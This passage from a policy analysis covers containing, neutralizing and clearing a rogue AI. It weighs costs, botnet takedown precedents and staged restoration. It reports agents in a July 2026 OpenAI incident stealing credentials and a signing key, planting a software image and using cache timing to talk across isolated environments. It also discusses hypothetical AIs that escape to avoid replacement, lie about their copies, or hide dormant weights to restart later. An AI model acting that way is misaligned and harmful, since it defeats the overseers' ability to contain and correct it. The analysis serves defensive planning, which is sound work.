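Suppose investigators could establish within a day whether the threat is real. Waiting would avoid the cost of cutting the network over a false alarm, but a real AI would have another day to spread. If q′ is the probability that the network cut fails after the delay, the expected cost of waiting is:

0.2 × (20 + q′ × 2,000) = 4 + 400q′

Cutting the network immediately has an expected cost of $80 billion, so waiting is cheaper only if the failure rate after the delay, q′, is below 0.19. The rate starts at 0.15, which leaves a margin of four percentage points. Any damage during the day of waiting would narrow that margin. In the RAND exercise, a simulated week passed before the players learned who was responsible.

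Delay can do harm even without an adversary. Toulouse School of Economics' *A Look Back at the Iberian Peninsula Blackout on April 28, 2025* reports a suspicion that grid operators' protective measures were late or inadequate. Such measures include reducing deliveries to some customers and disconnecting parts of the grid. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, so operators had almost no time to deliberate.

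Responders can also isolate the suspect system immediately and investigate while it is isolated. They would then cut the network only if the threat proved real and isolation had failed, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. These would be the difficult cases. If the network cut fails only where isolation would also have failed, its overall failure rate of 15% becomes 37.5% among them. The expected cost is then:

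0.05 + 0.08 × (20 + 0.375 × 2,000) ≈ $62 billion

This beats cutting the network immediately and is the best argument for escalating one step at a time. The advantage disappears if the delay raises the network cut's failure rate in the difficult cases from 37.5% to about 49%. It also disappears if responders can't tell whether isolation has worked, since an AI with a hidden copy elsewhere could let them believe it has worked.

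Responders should therefore choose the measure on the ladder that fits the situation, without having to try each one in order. They can start with the weakest when they can observe the result and the AI is spreading slowly, but should skip to a stronger one when a weak measure would mainly warn the AI.

### Irreversible losses and unknown probabilities

Comparing monetary costs assumes that society would survive the loss and could eventually recover. Nobody would be left to recover from human extinction, and there is no agreed price for it. At the top of Apollo Research's damage scale, more than $500 trillion, the power shutdown becomes cheaper than the network cut once the probability of a real threat passes about 1%. Putting an even higher price on extinction would justify a blackout on weaker evidence.

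That conclusion is hard to accept because a long blackout would also cause irreversible harm, including the deaths of people who depend on ventilators. Gruetzemacher demands extremely high confidence before any Class 2 measure, and this requirement guards against causing a blackout over a far-fetched scenario. But he concedes that responders may be unable to reach such confidence quickly, so a strict requirement could rule out the measure in the kind of emergency for which he reserves it.

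Because some outcomes are irreversible, responders have a stronger reason to use measures they can undo. They can reconnect a data center after a false alarm, though customers will have lost some work, but they can't easily recall an AI that has spread to thousands of machines. Early isolation causes modest disruption, gives responders time to learn more, and lets them take more drastic measures later.

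Nobody has a record of past AI incidents from which to calculate p for a catastrophic loss of control. Responders may still be able to act, because they don't need an exact value. In the original example, they need to know only whether p is above or below 4%. If advisers' estimates range from 10% to 60%, their disagreement doesn't change the decision, but it does if the estimates range from 0.1% to 60%, because some then fall below 4%.

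Another approach is to choose the measure with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much more a measure costs than the best choice in hindsight. Cutting the network is the best option in the table if the threat is real, and it wastes $20 billion if the threat is false. Its worst-case regret is $20 billion, compared with $480 billion for isolation, $600 billion for the power shutdown and $1.68 trillion for doing nothing.

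This method ignores probability, so following it would mean cutting the network for every rumour. At one rumour a month, the cuts would cost $240 billion a year. Responders need a minimum standard of evidence before they use it, because the public soon loses trust in people or automatic breakers that keep raising false alarms.

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven indicators for monitoring the risk of losing control, including deception and attempts to avoid shutdown. Responders could reasonably assign a higher p to a system that had shown several of them. But nobody knows how to turn such signs into a probability, and small differences in p can matter. In the example, a p of 5% would justify the network cut if it cost $20 billion but not if it cost $60 billion.

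The other inputs are uncertain too. Nobody has tested how often these measures would contain an adversarial AI, and the loss estimates come from imagined scenarios. The calculation is most useful for showing which estimates matter. Improving a precise-looking estimate of C won't help much if the decision depends on whether the network cut fails 15% or 50% of the time.

### Preparing for a shutdown

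Governments and companies can reduce C before an incident by making shutdowns easier to survive. In the example, halving the cost of the network cut would lower its break-even probability from 4% to 2%. If the power shutdown cost $200 billion instead of $600 billion, and the network cut still cost $20 billion, shutting down power would become the best choice once responders were at least 90% sure the threat was real.

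Stocks help most when new supplies can't arrive in time. The International Energy Agency's commentary *Colonial pipeline outage in the United States underscores risks to energy supplies* explains why alternatives to the pipeline were limited. Ships and barges could carry about 800,000 barrels a day to the southern part of the East Coast, a third of the pipeline's capacity. Fuel from Europe would have taken at least ten days to arrive. The closure lasted six days, during which the region depended largely on fuel that was already nearby.

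A town with five days of fuel can get through a five-day closure with little disruption if people buy normally. On the sixth day, ambulances and food deliveries start to compete for what is left. Panic buying could cause this shortage sooner, so authorities need a way to ration supplies.

Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after global catastrophes. He says no country has acted on this research. Medicines need separate planning, since some must stay cold and some patients can't miss a dose. He adds that losing natural gas would be especially dangerous in a cold winter.

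Backup power keeps hospitals, water pumps and communications running when a blackout begins, but only until the batteries or fuel run out. A hospital with three days of diesel needs deliveries after that. Operators also have to keep backup power from reaching the computers they are trying to shut down.

Offline procedures let people work without the network. Shops can accept cash, pharmacies can keep printed lists of essential prescriptions, and grid engineers can use radios. The Iberian blackout stopped payments and most network traffic on the same day, so a plan that replaced only one would have left people without the other. Players in the RAND exercise wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure in place before a crisis.

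These preparations cost money even if no AI ever escapes. If a programme saves $10 billion in an incident with a 2% chance of happening each year, its expected benefit is $200 million a year from AI containment alone. The total benefit is larger because the preparations also help when storms, wars and ordinary cyberattacks interrupt the same services.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become routine. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. If he is right, a country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could gain more from it economically than an early adopter. His argument rests on hypothetical scenarios and mostly concerns incidents far below a global catastrophe. It supports spending on resilience but does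 not show that any country could withstand a Class 2 shutdown.

Reducing the harm a shutdown would cause also makes a decision to order one more credible. A leader who knows that hospitals have power and shops have food is more likely to approve a network cut than one who expects people to die within days. However, a government could use an easy shutdown for other purposes, such as suppressing protests, as Egypt did when it cut off the internet. Preparations that help people live without a network are harder to abuse than a central switch that turns it off.

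### Whether preparation would deter a rogue AI

Gruetzemacher claims that preparation could also deter an AI from trying to take control. An AI has less chance of success if people are prepared to shut down its infrastructure, but this deters it only if it believes they will go through with it. Signalling therefore matters here, though it plays little part in his escalation ladder.

His argument requires an AI that plans ahead, understands the preparations, and has something to lose. Suppose an AI values a successful escape at 100, a failed one at 0, and continued obedience at 10. It gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 10%. Preparations that reduce the chance from 20% to 5% would deter it.

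An AI that expects its developer to replace it may have little to gain from obedience. If it values obedience at only 1, it would try to escape even with a 5% chance of success. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems facing replacement may take significant risks.

The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes another reason to act early. An AI asked to design its successor might be unable to ensure that the successor shares its goals. If it considers the task too risky, it may flee while it still can.

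Preparation could strengthen this incentive if the AI sees it coming. If its chance is 20% today and it expects 5% next year, the first AI in the example does best by escaping now. Governments might avoid this by completing important protections before announcing them, but protections don't deter while they are secret. Governments could also start with measures that take effect quickly, to shorten the time between the warning and the protection.

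An early escape attempt may still be better for people than a later one, because an AI without money, spare copies or control of infrastructure should be easier to contain. Preparation might therefore make an attempt more likely this year while making a catastrophe less likely overall. That benefit depends on responders detecting the early attempt, because an AI that escapes unnoticed could still become entrenched.

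No experiment has shown that the prospect of an infrastructure shutdown deters an AI. An AI with a narrow aim might not consider how a government would respond. OpenAI's agents in July, for example, were mainly trying to understand a test's scorer. Accidents involve no intent that could be deterred. The stronger argument for stockpiles, backup power and offline procedures is therefore that they reduce the harm of a shutdown, whatever an AI believes.

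## Neutralization: removing every copy and every way back

Losses from containment grow each day it lasts, and responders can lift it safely only when the AI has no way to return. Neutralization therefore has to remove not only the copies of the AI but also anything that could let a copy back in. In OpenAI's failed first cleanup, in July 2026, responders removed the intruders' access but left the model in use, and a different model later got in with a key that earlier agents had left behind.

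Gruetzemacher explains why this step is necessary but doesn't set out a procedure. Ordinary incident response and OpenAI's experience suggest that responders should first list everything they have to remove, then cut it all off at the same time, rebuild the affected machines, replace the keys, and lock away or destroy the weights.

### What responders have to find

| Item | Where responders can look | How they can remove it |
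|---|---|---|
| Running instances | Job schedulers, activity on accelerators, cloud bills | Freeze the machine, save its memory, then shut it down |
| Stored weights | Storage systems, backups, download logs | Keep at most one locked copy and delete the rest |
| Derived models | Training records | Withdraw them until tests show that they are safe |
| Credentials | Records of logins and newly issued keys | Replace the signing keys and cancel everything issued with the old ones |
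| Footholds | Unfamiliar accounts, scheduled programs, altered software | Rebuild the machine |
| Outside accounts | Payment records, network logs, files the AI left behind | Have the provider freeze the account and preserve its contents |

The list of copies and ways back grows as responders work through it. A running instance may hold the password to a storage account, which may in turn contain keys to another company's servers. OpenAI learned from files in an outside account that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

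Exact copies of the weights are fairly easy to recognize. A computer can calculate a fingerprint from a file's contents, and identical files have identical fingerprints. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so the search will miss a copy that someone has trained further or compressed. To find those copies, responders need training records that show which model each later one came from. Some models also learn from the original's output without containing any of its weights. Such a model doesn't necessarily share the original's faults, but it needs testing before it goes back into use.

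Money is also a way back, because an AI with money can rent new machines. When several governments took down Qakbot, a criminal network that had infected more than 700,000 computers, they also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

### Cutting everything off together

Removing one copy can warn the others, which might move, delete logs, issue themselves new credentials or stop all activity until the search ends. Some ordinary malware already reacts to being cut off. NIST's 2012 guide describes a program that regularly contacts another machine and overwrites or encrypts the disk when the contact fails, so responders who unplugged the network cable would lose their evidence.

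Working through the copies one by one may also be too slow. If there are N copies, each copy makes g new ones an hour and responders remove r an hour, then:

change in copies per hour = g × N − r

Suppose there are 50 copies and each makes a new one every 20 hours. Together they produce 2.5 an hour, so a team that removes two an hour never finishes. A team that removes three an hour needs about 36 hours and has to remove 107 copies, because 57 new ones are made during that time. If containment has stopped the copying, the same team finishes in about 17 hours and removes only the original 50.

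Containment also gives responders time to complete the list before they act on it. It is better to wait until the list is complete unless the AI can still do serious damage, in which case they may have to act early and accept that they will miss something. They should plan the removal over channels the AI can't read, such as separate phones and laptops that have never been on the affected network. OpenAI's agents had obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so an adversary in their position might have watched the preparations.

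### Rebuilding machines and keeping the evidence

Cleaning a machine removes only what responders recognize. Rebuilding it from a trusted copy of its software also removes unnoticed changes on its disks, but not malware in its firmware. The trusted copy has to be older than the intrusion. Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's package service on June 26, so a backup from July 1 could have restored their access.

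This work is expensive even against ordinary malware. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that a North Carolina school district's network was down for about two weeks in 2017 after the Emotet malware infected it. The district lost more than $1.4 million, including the cost of replacement computers. US state and local governments have spent up to $1 million repairing the damage from each Emotet infection. At that upper figure, cleaning up 1,000 organisations would cost $1 billion, not counting losses from containment.

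Gruetzemacher suggests that AI data centers could have a safe mode, in which machines start up for diagnosis before they return to normal work. He also describes two extreme ways to be confident that the threat is gone. Society could leave some containment measures in place forever, for example by restoring power but not networks, or it could replace all the network and computing equipment. He doubts that anyone would choose either unless the damage had come close to threatening human existence.

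Responders have to replace keys in the right order, because an intruder that still controls the machine that issues credentials will get the new ones too. They should rebuild that machine first, then replace its signing key, and only then issue new credentials to staff and software.

Throughout, responders have to save evidence before they destroy anything, partly because the records show when the intrusion began and therefore which backups are safe. Shutting a machine down erases its working memory, which may hold an agent's instructions, its latest messages and the keys it was using. Responders can often freeze a virtual machine and save its memory to a file, which stops the agent immediately and keeps the record.

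The model itself is the hardest piece of evidence to handle. Investigators can use a preserved copy to test whether their monitors would catch it and whether derived models behave the same way. But the copy is also a way back, since somebody could steal it or decide to run it. A developer can encrypt the weights and divide the key among several people, so that no one can unlock them alone. Destroying the key later makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including copies nobody has found, but doesn't affect unencrypted copies. The case for keeping a copy weakens as the model gets more dangerous, because the harm from a theft grows while what investigators can learn stays about the same.

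### Accidents and adversaries

An accident may need little of this. If two companies' purchasing agents have been bidding against each other in a loop, engineers can disconnect them, cancel the pending orders, fix the bidding rule and restart the agents.

He also warns that some accidents will be much harder to clear up and that in practice there will be no clear line between easy and hard cases. Knight Capital's faulty trading function was still present on all eight of its servers, so disconnecting one would have left seven that could fail in the same way. If agents build a new connection after engineers remove the old one, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board, responders should stop treating the incident as a simple accident.

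An adversarial system may still be running while people try to remove it. Gruetzemacher expects that it could use the same abilities it used to escape, including persuasion and deception. It might offer to list its own copies and leave one out. Its answers could still give investigators leads, but they would need independent evidence before crossing anything off the list. The people who approve each removal shouldn't be the ones who talk to the AI. Ideally, nobody would talk to it unless they needed something they couldn't get another way.

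The rogue AI may also have left dormant copies, stored weights that aren't running. These copies don't need to send messages, so a monitor has little to detect. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides its weights across ordinary devices and arranges to restart when the world begins to relax containment.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the AI would need long-term planning and strong hacking or persuasion skills to gain access to so many devices. A dormant copy also needs computing power, working credentials and some way to start. Responders who can't find the stored files can still make them much less dangerous by replacing credentials, repairing the flaws the AI used and watching the machines large enough to run it.

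### Emotet's removal and return

The nearest precedents for large-scale removal are operations against botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals or spies control remotely. One botnet, Emotet, spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected machines. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its infrastructure, which included several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

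Police used the servers to reach the infected computers. They replaced the malware stored on the servers with their own file, which the computers downloaded as a routine Emotet update. The file stopped the criminals from communicating with an infected computer, but it didn't remove other malware that had arrived through Emotet. In this respect, it contained the threat without neutralizing it. The Justice Department counted about 1.6 million computers worldwide that appeared to have had Emotet between April 2020 and January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States.

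Controlling the servers didn't give police immediate access to every machine. An FBI affidavit from the Justice Department (2021) reports that about 2,000 US computers had received the file by February 19, more than three weeks after the operation began. Thousands of others known to have been actively infected had not received it. Some owners may have cleaned or replaced their computers by then, so these figures don't show how many were still infected.

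German police later used the infrastructure to send a module that uninstalled Emotet on April 25, 2021, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021). The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes this as effectively wiping out the botnet. The botnet returned less than seven months later, and Duncan's *Emotet Returns* (2021) examines emails it sent on November 15.

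Emotet returned through TrickBot, a separate botnet whose infected machines began installing it again. Security companies had shut down 94% of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), of the security company Check Point, counted more than 140,000 new victims in the following 11 months. The Record had expected Emotet to have great difficulty regaining its former size within months. Ladutska and colleagues estimated that by December 2021 Emotet's activity was at least half its level in January, before the takedown. The new version also used different encryption.

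The uninstall module removed the copies on victims' computers, but the operators could still make more and had a way to deliver them. Police had arrested two people. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator quoted by CyberScoop's Lyngaas, argued at the time of the takedown that success often depends more on detaining the main people behind a botnet than on seizing its equipment.

### Deleting PlugX

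PlugX is malware that gives spies remote control of a computer. Mustang Panda, a hacking group that the US government says China paid, released a version in 2020 that copies itself onto USB flash drives. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports that this version spread out of control, which probably led its operators to abandon the server that managed it.

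In September 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over the abandoned server's internet address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that over six months, infected computers contacted their server from more than 2.5 million addresses, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. The malware did little to check who was sending its commands, and it had a built-in command to delete itself, so one short reply from the server was enough to remove it from a computer.

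Infected flash drives were a harder problem because they could put the worm back on a cleaned computer. Aimé and Meslay also designed a program that would clean any drive plugged in at the time, but it would have had to rearrange and delete people's files, and it couldn't reach drives that weren't plugged in. Most of the countries' later cleanup used the simpler command, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. This was less intrusive, but it left infected drives as a known route for reinfection.

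Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to remove the malware because sending commands to other people's computers raised legal problems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 showed interest in removing the malware and ten did so. Those ten sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, an average of nearly 11 per address. The average may be this high because several computers can share an address and flash drives may have reinfected some computers.

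In the United States, the FBI first tested that the commands worked and didn't affect legitimate functions or collect people's files. It then obtained nine successive warrants, starting in August 2024. By the time the last expired on January 3, 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers. Courthouse News reports that French police had controlled the server infrastructure since July 2024.

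### What the authorities needed

US investigators relied on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure in the Emotet case. Under the rule, quoted in another Justice Department affidavit, a judge can authorize remote searches outside their district if activities related to a crime may have occurred within it. One provision covers damaged computers in five or more districts, so investigators don't need a separate judge for each. In April 2021, the FBI also used this authority against footholds, asking a Texas court for permission to uninstall web shells (small programs that give an intruder remote control of a server) from Microsoft Exchange email servers (Justice Department, 2021).

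A warrant of this kind could help against a rogue AI, but it has limits. It rests on a criminal investigation, and it isn't clear how the law would treat an AI that nobody deliberately sent to attack anything. It applies only to US computers, and each PlugX warrant lasted for a limited time. The authorities also had time to go slowly with PlugX, which the FBI had observed since at least 2012, according to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant.

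Technical access might be harder to obtain than it was for Emotet and PlugX. Computers infected with that malware received commands from servers, so whoever controlled the servers could command the computers to delete it. Copies of a rogue AI could each work independently, without a central server that responders could seize and use to delete them. Responders would then have to gain access to each machine through its owner, its cloud provider or a security flaw.

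A rogue AI might also adapt during the operation, and could respond within minutes. Emotet's operators, by contrast, took months to rebuild, and nobody at Mustang Panda seems to have defended the abandoned PlugX network. Fokker's advice to arrest the operators would help only if a person was running or sheltering the AI.

Cloud companies should find it easier to notice a large AI than a small piece of malware, at least on their own machines. Malware may take up less than a megabyte, and almost any computer can run it, whereas a capable model needs powerful hardware.

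Aimé and Meslay warn that someone else can take over a botnet that appears dead, as they did with a PlugX botnet for $7. If a rogue AI's copies report to a particular internet address, responders should take control of the address and keep it. If the registration lapses, a criminal or another AI could take control of any surviving copies.

### AI tools that hunt other AI

Without a deletion command, authorities might want software that could find and remove a rogue AI. Vermeer examines two hypothetical tools of this kind. A "hunter/killer AI" would enter the systems where a rogue AI had spread and delete it. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto the same systems and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI.

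Both tools would need strong hacking skills to get into machines and stay there. Vermeer considers this achievable, since by then someone would already have built a rogue AI with those skills. He doubts that people could control the hunter, because it would have to defeat an adaptable opponent and still obey them, and these aims may conflict. Restrictions that keep the hunter safe could make it too weak, but giving it as much freedom as its target could create a second rogue AI. Governments could give the hunter entire data centers, which might be an important advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal computing power from scattered machines.

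Digital vermin would have to change themselves quickly enough to survive on new systems, and a capable rogue AI might still learn to remove them. Vermeer suggests they should ideally have a kill switch so people could remove them after the crisis. But the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

Vermeer proposed both tools to stop a rogue AI's activity and to remove it. Gruetzemacher thinks they are more useful for neutralization because they can't immediately cut off what an AI needs to survive, as shutting down a data center or network can. That argument is convincing for the hunter but weaker for the vermin, which compete for computing power that a dormant copy doesn't use. Vermin might help reveal an active copy, but they would mainly slow it down, which is closer to containment.

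If responders have cut the network to contain the rogue AI, the hunter can't spread across it either. They would have to install the hunter by hand or open a tightly controlled connection, and keep some trusted data centers running to preserve its advantage in computing power.

The hunter could also delete the wrong software. Suppose it searches a million machines, 100 of which hold a copy of the rogue AI. If it finds 95 of those copies and makes a mistake on one in 10,000 clean machines, it will wrongly delete software on about 100 machines. More than half of its deletions would be mistakes, and some might affect hospitals or power stations. Having people confirm each deletion would prevent many of these errors but slow the hunter down.

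The computer worm Welchia, also called Nachi, shows what can go wrong with a much simpler tool. In August 2003, a worm named Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix for it. Its author had programmed it to remove itself the following year. But its search for new machines created so much traffic that it overloaded networks, disrupting Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network.

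Welchia had a helpful purpose and an expiry date, but it still did considerable harm because nobody had tested it on the networks it entered or could control how fast it spread. The police who removed Emotet and PlugX avoided this danger by using commands that didn't copy themselves and sending them only to computers that contacted a server the police controlled. A hunter that people install on chosen machines would be slower than one that spreads by itself, but much easier to stop.

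### Weights that anyone can download

Removing every copy is realistic only while few people have the weights. Once a developer publishes them, thousands of people may download copies that the developer can't recall. A leak has the same effect. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Copies continued to circulate after Meta asked websites to take them down.

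Somani and colleagues add that people can run and modify such models without anyone monitoring them. Many of the modified copies would have new fingerprints, so even a search of every large hosting site would miss some.

What neutralization can achieve depends on why the AI went rogue. If the cause lies in one agent's setup, such as its instructions, saved memory or tools, other people's copies of the weights aren't part of the threat. Responders can stop the agent and its replicas, erase their saved instructions, freeze their money and cancel their credentials. Someone could later build a similar agent, but that would be a new incident.

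The cause may instead lie in the weights, for example if training produced a model that tries to escape whenever it can. Every new instance is then a potential rogue AI, and anyone with the file can start one. Hosting sites could withdraw the model, cloud companies could refuse to run it, and software makers could repair the flaws it exploits. These measures would make escapes rarer and easier to stop, but they would have to continue for as long as people kept copies.

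Like cutting off computing power, these restrictions work best on the largest models. They would also affect people who use the model safely. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with an open-weight model after commercial models refused, so withdrawing such models could deprive defenders of a useful tool. That loss is easier to justify when tests show that the weights themselves are dangerous than when one badly configured agent caused the trouble.

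Responders cannot delete every copy of a published model, so if they made this a condition for lifting containment, they would never lift it. A more practical aim is to remove all the instances that are out of control, take away the access and money they have gained, and ensure that any new instance would have to start from nothing. This can restore control even while the weights remain available, provided that people can detect and stop new instances before they spread.

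## Checking that the threat is gone and restoring services

Before lifting containment, responders need a clearance check to confirm they have removed the threat. OpenAI's failed cleanup in early July shows how easily a system can pass a weak check while the threat remains. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but if each had a 10% chance of success, all three would still fail 73% of the time.

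### Why silence proves little

Silence is good evidence only if a surviving copy would probably have done something that responders could see. The effect of any check that finds nothing follows from Bayes' rule:

chance of a copy after a clean result = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Here p is the chance of a hidden copy before the check, and m is the chance that the check misses a copy if one exists. The formula assumes that responders rule out false alarms.

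Suppose p, the chance that a copy survived, is 30%, and responders see nothing for a month. If a surviving copy had an 80% chance of revealing itself in that month, the chance that one exists falls to about 8%. If the copy was dormant and had only a 1% chance of revealing itself, the chance that one exists stays at almost 30%.

Gruetzemacher describes how such a copy could wait. Before containment, the AI leaves a program that reads news and private messages for signs that restrictions are ending. When the program finds them, it restarts the AI with instructions the AI wrote in advance. Keeping the restrictions in place longer would not expose this program, because it does not restart the AI until they are ending. Waiting helps more after an accident, when no AI is trying to hide.

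Missing traces can mislead responders too. OpenAI's chronology records that machines and storage created by agents were deleted on July 19, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. It doesn't identify who deleted them. If the agents did, responders could learn little about what the agents had done from a lack of leftover files. Searching only for hidden programs would also have missed the stolen signing key, which was enough to let agents back in.

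### How much a clean search proves

A search can find a copy that is doing nothing. If it finds 90% of hidden copies, m is 0.1, and a clean result lowers the chance of a copy from 30% to about 4%:

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.041

A second clean search lowers the chance that a hidden copy remains to about 0.4%, if the two searches' failures are independent. But neither team may be able to search some places, such as home computers that appear in no company's records. If 5% of hidden copies would be in such places, repeated searches can't lower the chance below about 2%.

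| Clean searches | Chance of a copy if searches are independent | Chance if they share a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| One | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Two | 0.43% | 2.2% |
| Three | 0.04% | 2.1% |

If the starting estimate is 60% instead of 30%, one clean search leaves a 13% chance. Responders would have to base the starting estimate on details of the incident, such as how long the system had outbound access before they cut it.

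When searches find copies of the AI, the overlap between their results can be used to estimate how many remain. Suppose one team finds 40 copies and another finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The second team found 60% of the first team's copies (24 of 40), so its 30 copies are probably about 60% of the total, which puts the total at about 50. Together the teams found 46, leaving about four. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method underestimates the total if some copies are harder to find than others, as an adversary's best-hidden copies would be.

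Each search also prolongs containment. Suppose a search takes ten days, containment costs $800 million a day (roughly the cost of cutting off the US internet), and the AI's return would cause $2 trillion in losses. Each search then costs $8 billion. A second independent search reduces the expected loss by about $74 billion, far more than it costs. A third reduces it by $7.7 billion, slightly less than it costs. If the searches share the blind spot, the third reduces it by only about $2 billion, and responders should instead spend the time finding a way to search the places they have missed.

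### Stronger evidence

Responders can reduce blind spots by listing every machine, account and set of weights that the AI could have reached, and recording how they cleared each one. A list built only from staff reports can be wrong, as OpenAI learned in July when its staff overlooked a checkpoint. Comparing job schedules with cloud bills and electricity use would make such gaps easier to notice, because each record comes from a different system.

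Searches are independent only if they rely on different people, tools and records. Two teams that read the same altered log will make the same mistake. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Such a second opinion is useful, but reviewers are more independent if they can choose where to look and publish what they find.

Investigation may be cheap compared with a long shutdown. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This estimate excludes staff time, and searching other people's computers would cost far more.

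Rebuilding a machine reduces the need to find everything hidden on it, but only if the replacement software is clean. On July 9, agents got OpenAI's package service to store a software image they controlled under the name of a trusted one. A test machine built from that image could have run the agents' code, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Before installing replacement software, responders should compare its fingerprints with records kept outside the affected network.

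### Restoring services in stages

Even several good searches leave some chance of a hidden copy. A monitored trial release gives that copy an opportunity to act while responders can still stop it. The safe mode that Gruetzemacher recommends would come first, with checks that engineers have automated as far as possible. He doesn't set out the later stages, but a cautious restoration might look like this:

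| Stage | What runs | Connections | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe mode | Diagnostic tools from trusted copies | None | Responders have cleared every item on the inventory | The operator and an independent reviewer |
| Isolated services | A few essential services, without AI agents | Only between named machines | No unexplained activity during a set period | The head of the response |
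| Limited reconnection | Services in one region or industry | Approved addresses, with limits on data transfers | Clean monitoring and a successful test of the cutoff | The authority that ordered containment |
| Normal service | Everything except the rogue model | Normal, with extra monitoring | Repeated searches remain clean | The same authority, after an outside review |

Responders can learn little from a successful trial about machines that weren't in it. If they reconnect 100 of 10,000 machines as a trial and one of the 10,000 holds a copy of the AI, there is only a 1% chance that the trial includes that machine. They therefore need to watch each new group as it comes back.

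The length of each stage depends on how quickly a copy would reveal itself. If an active copy has a 20% chance of doing so each day, monitoring will catch it within ten days 89% of the time and within three weeks 99% of the time. Neither period will catch a copy that stays inactive until the whole network is back, so monitoring has to continue after the last stage, and responders shouldn't reveal exactly what they are monitoring. They can't keep the reopening secret, because patients need to know when their hospital will take appointments again.

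Limits on connections need testing too. Before OpenAI restarted training in October, it had agents look for ways to communicate between isolated environments. The Hans India reported that the agents succeeded by using timing differences in a processor's cache, its small store of fast memory, without a network connection or a shared file they could write to. Engineers who had checked only network traffic would have thought the environments were separate. For high-risk work, it would be safer if isolated systems didn't share a processor.

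Responders can also replace one containment measure with another as services return. Gruetzemacher suggests that responders who have cut the power but left the networks on might disconnect the networks before restoring power. Lights and medical equipment would work again, but any copy of the AI that restarted would have trouble reaching other machines.

They should decide before the first stage what will lead them to reimpose containment, because after weeks of disruption people will be inclined to explain away a strange signal. A simple rule might be that any use of a cancelled credential sends the affected region back to safe mode. Anyone on duty should be able to trigger that step, even though lifting containment requires senior approval. A false alarm would then delay one region, which is much less disruptive than containing the AI a second time across the whole network.

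### OpenAI's restart conditions

OpenAI's restart after the July incident followed some of these principles. OpenAI first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each workload, such as a training run or a test, could resume. It kept ExploitGym off and didn't automatically clear even lower-risk cyber tests.

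The new conditions covered several things that had gone wrong in July. Code written by models had to run in stronger sandboxes. Breaking into one service was not supposed to be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. Monitoring became mandatory for all reinforcement learning and tests that used tools and involved models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Work involving Astra or cyber models had to meet the strictest standards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a safer restart requires extra computing power for as long as the monitoring continues.

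OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This lets researchers study the problem while other work waits, but safety work can also be risky. ExploitGym, for example, was part of OpenAI's safety testing.

The company also set a rule for stopping work again. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On July 19, agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert. A 30-minute limit might have stopped them first, if staff had treated an alert about unusual account activity as one of the most serious.

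According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had held back on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

OpenAI also tested whether models would repeat the behaviour seen in July. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and put tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but tests can easily miss a rare behaviour. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of behaving well in 100 tests in a row. A capable model might also recognize that it is being tested.

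The September breach, which involved a configuration error, came about three weeks after the large run resumed. OpenAI had already warned in its incident report that checking security once isn't enough, because engineers keep changing the systems and can accidentally open new gaps. Responders therefore need to repeat the clearance check whenever someone makes a significant change.

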